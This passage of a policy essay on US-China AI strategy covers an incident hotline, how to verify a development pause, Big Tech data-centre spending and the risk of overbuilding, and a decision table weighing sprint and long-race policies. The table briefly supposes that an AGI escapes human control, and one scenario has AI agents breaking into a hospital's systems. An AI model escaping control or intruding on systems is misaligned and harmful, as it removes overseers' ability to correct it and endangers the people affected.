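- A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November.
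- A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some people have compared to the telephone hotline of the Cold War.

The White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test that went wrong. The published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have to report it, how quickly, or whether Beijing should treat the report as an apology or as cover for an attack. The channel is useful only if the two governments use it, and both have reasons to keep such failures secret.

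CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Trump sees the channel as a way to handle accidents and does not want joint safety rules.

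Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who studies every target or an officer who approves a list of a hundred in a minute.

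The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are easy to make, because no general wants a machine to start a war and neither government can inspect the other's command software.

None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that keeping ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published definition of an incident, or a first exchange of incident reports, would be better evidence of progress than another broad statement.

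### Checking that a rival has really slowed down

Neither country gains much from a limit on AI unless it can tell whether the other is complying. Inspection could help the two countries escape the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, but Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

A more basic problem, according to Leicht, is that the industry hasn't agreed on what to limit. Pacing could mean limits on models' abilities, on the chips a company uses for research, or on how it divides resources between building new models and running existing ones. Amodei has proposed a waiting period and limits on abilities. Lifland prefers a cap on computing power for research, partly because regulators would otherwise have to make contested judgments about whether each model is safe.

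For a waiting period, an inspector has to establish several facts:

| What to establish | How to check it | How feasible it is now |
|---|---|---|
| When the company finished training the model | Training records | Good, if the company admits inspectors |
| Whether the model is much more capable than the last | Tests that both sides accept | Fair; good tests are running out |
| What staff use the model for during the wait | Usage records and interviews | Fair; safety and capability research overlap |
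| Whether the company has chips the inspectors don't know about | Sales records, site visits, electricity use | Fair in America, poor in China |
| What a foreign data centre is computing | Resident inspectors or checks built into chips | Poor; neither exists between the two countries |

Embedded evaluators could do most of this today inside a cooperative American company. METR's study of Anthropic showed that a company can give outsiders access to its records and staff, and Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But Anthropic could choose whether to admit METR and what to redact. A law would have to give evaluators the right to stay after finding something embarrassing to the company, and to show the evidence to a regulator.

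The purpose of the work would be hardest to judge. An engineer who asks the new model to find errors in a training program might be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Evaluators could examine a sample of such requests. They would miss small violations but should notice if hundreds of researchers spent the wait building the next model.

Checking China's compliance from outside is much harder, especially with a waiting period. A data centre uses about the same electricity whether its newest model is serving customers or designing its successor, so satellites can't detect the difference. A complete halt would be easier to detect, because idle chips use far less power. Amodei rejects a halt in favour of the more moderate waiting period, which would therefore need more intrusive inspection.

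Counting chips would help enforce rules that limit computing power, but the current counts are poor. Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips alone is so wide that it could easily hide a secret training project, though the project's electricity use might still reveal it.

Chips themselves might eventually provide evidence of how they were used. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would later show inspectors how the model had got from one snapshot to the next, and the inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to see whether the results matched. A country could then prove what its chips had been doing without opening the whole project to a rival. Both governments would first have to trust the chips and know where they all were, and neither condition holds today.

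China's habit of publishing models helps for now, because when a company such as Z.ai releases a model's weights, American testers can measure its abilities without Beijing's permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with a model that OpenAI keeps in-house, so Beijing would have at least as much reason as Washington to demand inspections. But a waiting period is impossible to enforce on a published model, because anyone with enough chips can download it and use it for AI research the same day.

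## Dividing money between AI and other needs when forecasts may be wrong

Federal officials who divide money between AI and other needs control only a small part of what America spends on AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in all of fiscal year 2025, about as much as the four companies spent every day and a half that quarter.

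In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By October they expected to spend $720–740 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of this money isn't for AI. Amazon spent about $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud business, AWS, and much of the rest to things like warehouses.

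China spends far less, though estimates of its total are rougher. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach $84–98 billion that year, more than half of it from the government. Even if that total doubled in 2026, it would be about a quarter of what the four American companies are spending.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending | $720–740 billion | 2026 |
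| US government, AI research and development | $3.3 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| US government, AI for science | $5 billion | Pledged in July 2026 |
| China, public and private capital spending on AI | $84–98 billion | 2025, estimate |
| Alibaba, AI investment | $53 billion | Three years |
| Chinese state venture fund for AI and other technologies | $138 billion | About 20 years |

### The Genesis Mission

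The best-known new federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). That would require growth of about 7% a year. By October 2026 the department had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

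The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. But the money will come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office in the Department of Energy is diverting research money to it. His denial doesn't cover what the other agencies will give up.

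Genesis therefore competes for money mainly with other science, including the grants that pay doctoral students, and hardly at all with submarines. It fits the long race best because it uses AI in existing laboratories. It does little for the sprint, since $5 billion is about two days of the four companies' spending and none of it is meant to build AGI. A sceptic should ask how the department will measure scientific productivity, because if it counts papers, laboratories can reach the target by having AI write more of them.

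### Fighters, submarines and missiles

Webster's sprinters might give up the next fighter or attack submarine to fund AI, while his sceptics would rather buy ships and long-range missiles. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs the money in 2027, and cancelling the fighter and the submarine would free little by then. The Pentagon asked for about $3.5 billion for the fighter, now called the F-47, in fiscal year 2026. The Navy doesn't plan to buy the first of the new submarines until about 2040, so most of the savings from cancelling them would come in the 2040s.

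A federal sprint would also have to be very large to make much difference. Raising the four companies' spending by a tenth would take about $73 billion a year. Cancelling all Navy shipbuilding would not cover that, since the Navy requested about $47 billion for it in fiscal year 2026. Some of the money would be wasted, because companies are already waiting for chips and grid connections, and extra spending would partly push up prices.

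Public money achieves more when it funds work that companies have too little reason to fund themselves, such as protecting model weights from foreign spies and developing ways to verify an agreement with China. Both cost far less than a data centre campus.

Cutting weapons spending also fits badly with the sprinters' own forecast that Beijing may turn violent. A government that believes this should want more missiles and working ships over the next few years. The purchases the sceptics favour are therefore useful in a sprint too, and if any have to be delayed, they should be weapons that wouldn't be ready before AGI.

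### Whether companies are building too much

For now, the companies and their investors carry most of the risk of overbuilding. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

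They have promised to spend much more. At the end of October, IT之家 relayed a Bloomberg count of future commitments at Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which totalled about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of the contracts last for decades, and not all of them are for data centres. Meta's total includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's includes content licences. But Alphabet's commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year, to more than $1 trillion.

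Most of these promises don't yet appear on the companies' balance sheets. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026) describes the arrangement at Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture, mostly owned by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages, borrowed about $27 billion for the site by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site from 2029 for an initial four years and can extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves early, it has to cover any losses to the bondholders. Meta thinks this is unlikely, so it hasn't recorded the guarantee as a liability. The first four years of rent come to about $12.3 billion, less than half of what the venture borrowed, so the bondholders are relying heavily on Meta to stay or cover their losses.

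A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to earn to cover the four companies' spending. Google says about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 divides in the same way, and the buildings last 20 years on average, what they buy that year will lose about $92 billion in value a year. Fitzgerald thinks they could spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would add another $126 billion a year. To cover both years' purchases, AI would have to bring in about $218 billion a year, before electricity and interest. That is more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year in July.

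This doesn't prove that the companies are overbuilding. They have many other AI customers, and some of the equipment serves customers who don't use AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that even $220 billion of investment this year won't meet demand, according to IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026). AWS's revenue grew by 37% in the second quarter, its fastest growth since late 2021, and Jassy expects more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Paying customers are better evidence than a forecast of AGI, though some are AI developers spending investors' money. Meta has a weaker case. It admits its Muse models take a lot of computing power to run, and expects them to be profitable only after their costs fall more than tenfold and their revenue grows.

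If demand disappoints, some of the investment will still be useful. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre during the dot-com boom, and internet users benefited from it for decades. AI would leave less behind, because most of the money goes on chips that wear out or become obsolete within about six years. The buildings and grid connections would last, and for a few years cheap computing power might help hospitals and insurers adopt AI. The sceptics' fear of a financial crisis is more serious, because companies have borrowed so much. Washington can't easily stop them from overbuilding, but it can refuse to guarantee their debts, since guarantees would move the losses to taxpayers.

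### A decision table

A planner has to choose a policy before anyone knows whether AGI is near or whether the data centres will pay for themselves. The planner can imagine a few possible worlds and estimate how badly each policy would do in each. The losses below run from 0 (none) to 10 (worst). They are illustrative and don't come from a study, so readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

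| Policy | AGI soon and decisive | Steady diffusion | AI overbuilt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Long race | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sceptical | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

The sprint has a loss of 1 even when AGI is decisive, because it is expensive. If AI spreads steadily instead, a sprinting country has spent too much on training and too little on adoption. If AI disappoints, the country has neglected its other needs for nothing. The long race has a loss of 5 when AGI is decisive because America comes second, though it isn't left helpless as it would be under the sceptical policy.

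Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy in the same world. If AI is overbuilt, the sprint loses 7 and the sceptical policy loses nothing, so the sprint's regret is 7. The long race's largest regret in any world is 4, which is lower than the largest regret of either other policy, so it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't want to guess how likely each world is.

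Someone who is willing to guess can calculate expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that AGI is soon and decisive, and suppose the other two worlds are equally likely:

*sprint: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5.5*

*long race: p × 5 + (1 − p) × 2*

The two are equal when *p* is 3.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 47%. Above that, the sprint has the lower expected loss.

The most debatable number in the table is the long race's loss of 5, which assumes that a country can recover from coming second. Sprinters would say it can't, and most of their disagreement with marathoners could be about this one number. If the loss is 10, the sprint is better once *p* passes 28%, and the long race's largest regret rises to 9, compared with 7 for the sprint. The long race stops being the safest choice once the loss exceeds 8, because its largest regret is then greater than the sprint's.

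The table also assumes that America stays in control of the AGI it builds. Suppose there is about a 44% chance that control fails, and that failure raises the sprint's loss in the first world from 1 to 10. The sprint's expected loss there rises by 4 to 5, the same as the long race's. Since the sprint does worse in the other two worlds, no probability of AGI makes it the better choice. With a 20% chance of losing control, the sprint is better only if *p* is above 61%. A sprinter can object that a Chinese AGI might also escape control, which would make coming second worse. If the sprint loses 5 in the first world and the long race loses 10, the threshold is 41%.

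These thresholds are high compared with some forecasts. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is too low to justify a sprint at any of these thresholds, even if the explosion were certain to be decisive. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast of just over 50%, and thinks the first country would have an 80% chance of gaining a decisive lead, should put *p* at about 40%. They should sprint if the loss from coming second is 10 and control is assured, but not if the loss is 5.

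The sceptical policy beats the long race only if the chance that AI is overbuilt is above 62.5%, however the remaining probability is split between the other two worlds. Even that threshold is too low, because companies would overbuild whether or not the government joined in, so a sceptical government would still suffer from the crash. If its loss from the crash were 2 instead of 0, the chance of overbuilding would have to be above 83%.

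### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, describe a more detailed set of possible worlds in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the best models. Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds.

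| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Where to put the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project; the tightest chip controls |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead and take time for safety |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, but build up defences just as fast |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences; robotics |
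| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Steady research, industrial policy and rapid adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Medicine, education and safe exports |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, with public finance |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Follow commercial demand and sell widely |

Of the eight worlds, only World One might call for a Manhattan Project. Several things have to be true before such a project makes sense, though World One's probability isn't necessarily one in eight. Sullivan and Feldman would have officials plan for the world they think most likely and hedge against the worlds where America would be in the most danger. They favour policies that work in several worlds, and want officials to check which policies they could reverse and which would do harm if the forecast were wrong.

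Their framework is better than the three-world table at separating questions that people often mix up, such as whether AI will be powerful and whether a lead in it will last. But it includes no losses or probabilities, so it can help an official choose between kinds of spending but not decide how much to spend. It also has no world in which AI is a bad investment, which is the sceptic's main fear. Even World Eight assumes a useful technology that people want to buy.

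The evidence from public models and China's published plans fits Worlds Four and Eight best, because Chinese companies have followed American ones within months and Beijing has emphasised adoption. In both worlds America gains from selling its AI systems abroad, so spending on that effort looks safe whether or not superintelligence is possible. The situation would change to World Two or World Six if American companies kept their best models to themselves and China could no longer follow.

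America's choices can also change which world it is in. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A sprint could therefore turn World Four into World Three, where America has to pay for both a race and much stronger defences. The decision table leaves this out because its probabilities for each world stay the same whatever America chooses.

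### Signs for changing course

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch the pace of progress, how quickly rivals copy new abilities, and where China invests. Company accounts and market prices are worth adding to their list, since they may give the earliest warning of overbuilding.

| What to watch for | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that the pace of research has doubled again, at more than one company | Preparing to sprint |
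| Beijing pools its computing power, stops companies publishing their best models and buys every good chip it can | Sprinting, if the lead is short |
| China's lag in private tests keeps growing over several releases | A lead is worth more, but there is less need to hurry |
| Companies without AI specialists hand over whole jobs, and productivity rises for several years | More money for adoption |
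| Rental prices for current chips fall sharply while companies cut their orders for new ones | The sceptical position |
| Data centre owners can't refinance their debts, or tenants don't renew their leases | The sceptical position |

A single sign can easily mislead. In October Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 spending by $5 billion because, the company said, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut was therefore evidence of a shortage rather than a loss of confidence. Falling prices can also be read in two ways. Webster notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years. That could leave data centres empty if people wanted the same amount of AI, or fill them if people found many new uses for cheaper AI. Interpreting the price therefore requires data on the volume of use and orders for new chips.

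Share prices are also a poor guide. Sullivan and Feldman warn that investors may declare a bubble before AI reaches its potential, or keep spending long after progress has slowed.

Idle data centres are a late sign of overbuilding and would appear years after lenders noticed the problem. Once a company has bought its chips, it should run them for any customer who pays more than the cost of the electricity. The chips in the one-gigawatt campus described earlier lose about $2.5 billion in value a year, and power costs about $700 million a year. The owner would cut prices and keep the campus running even if annual revenue were only $1 billion, which would mean losing more than $2 billion a year.

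### Why switching is hard

Money that a company has already spent shouldn't affect whether it spends more, but people often keep going to avoid admitting a mistake. Commitments are different because a company that has signed a lease owes the rent even if it changes its mind, so finishing and using a disappointing data centre may be cheaper than walking away. American companies have made more than $3 trillion in such commitments, so they couldn't turn quickly to something else even if they all became sceptics.

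Some cuts to defence are just as hard to undo. A shipyard without orders loses its welders and designers. Britain let its submarine-building skills decline in the 1990s and had to bring in the American company Electric Boat to help with its next class. If a government cancelled its submarines to pay for a sprint and then found that AGI wasn't coming, it would get new submarines many years late. Delaying a programme while keeping its designers at work is a better hedge than cancelling it.

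Governments may also recognise that the world has changed too late to respond. Webster considers this delay most dangerous for sceptics, because they wait for proof and might then have to spend more than anyone else to catch up. The long-race position has the same weakness if the race has to end in a sprint. Agencies are already preparing budgets for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. METR needed 11 weeks inside one company to measure a change in the pace of research. If that pace keeps doubling, an official who waited for a second study and then for the next ordinary budget could easily miss the period when a sprint might have mattered.

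The remedy is to prepare for a change of strategy before it is needed, and Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of their worlds. For a sprint, this could include sites that already have permits and grid connections, contracts that let the government take over computing power in an emergency, and laboratories secure enough that China can't steal the result. Congress could also agree in advance what evidence would start or stop the funding, since a sprint will be even harder to end once companies and their home states depend on it.

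Preparation has a downside if AGI never comes. On the table's scale, suppose it reduces the long race's loss in the first world from 5 to 3 but adds 0.5 to its loss in each of the other two. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance that AGI is soon and decisive is above 20%. It also raises the probability above which a sprint is the better choice from 47% to 60%, because a country that can change course quickly has less reason to sprint now.
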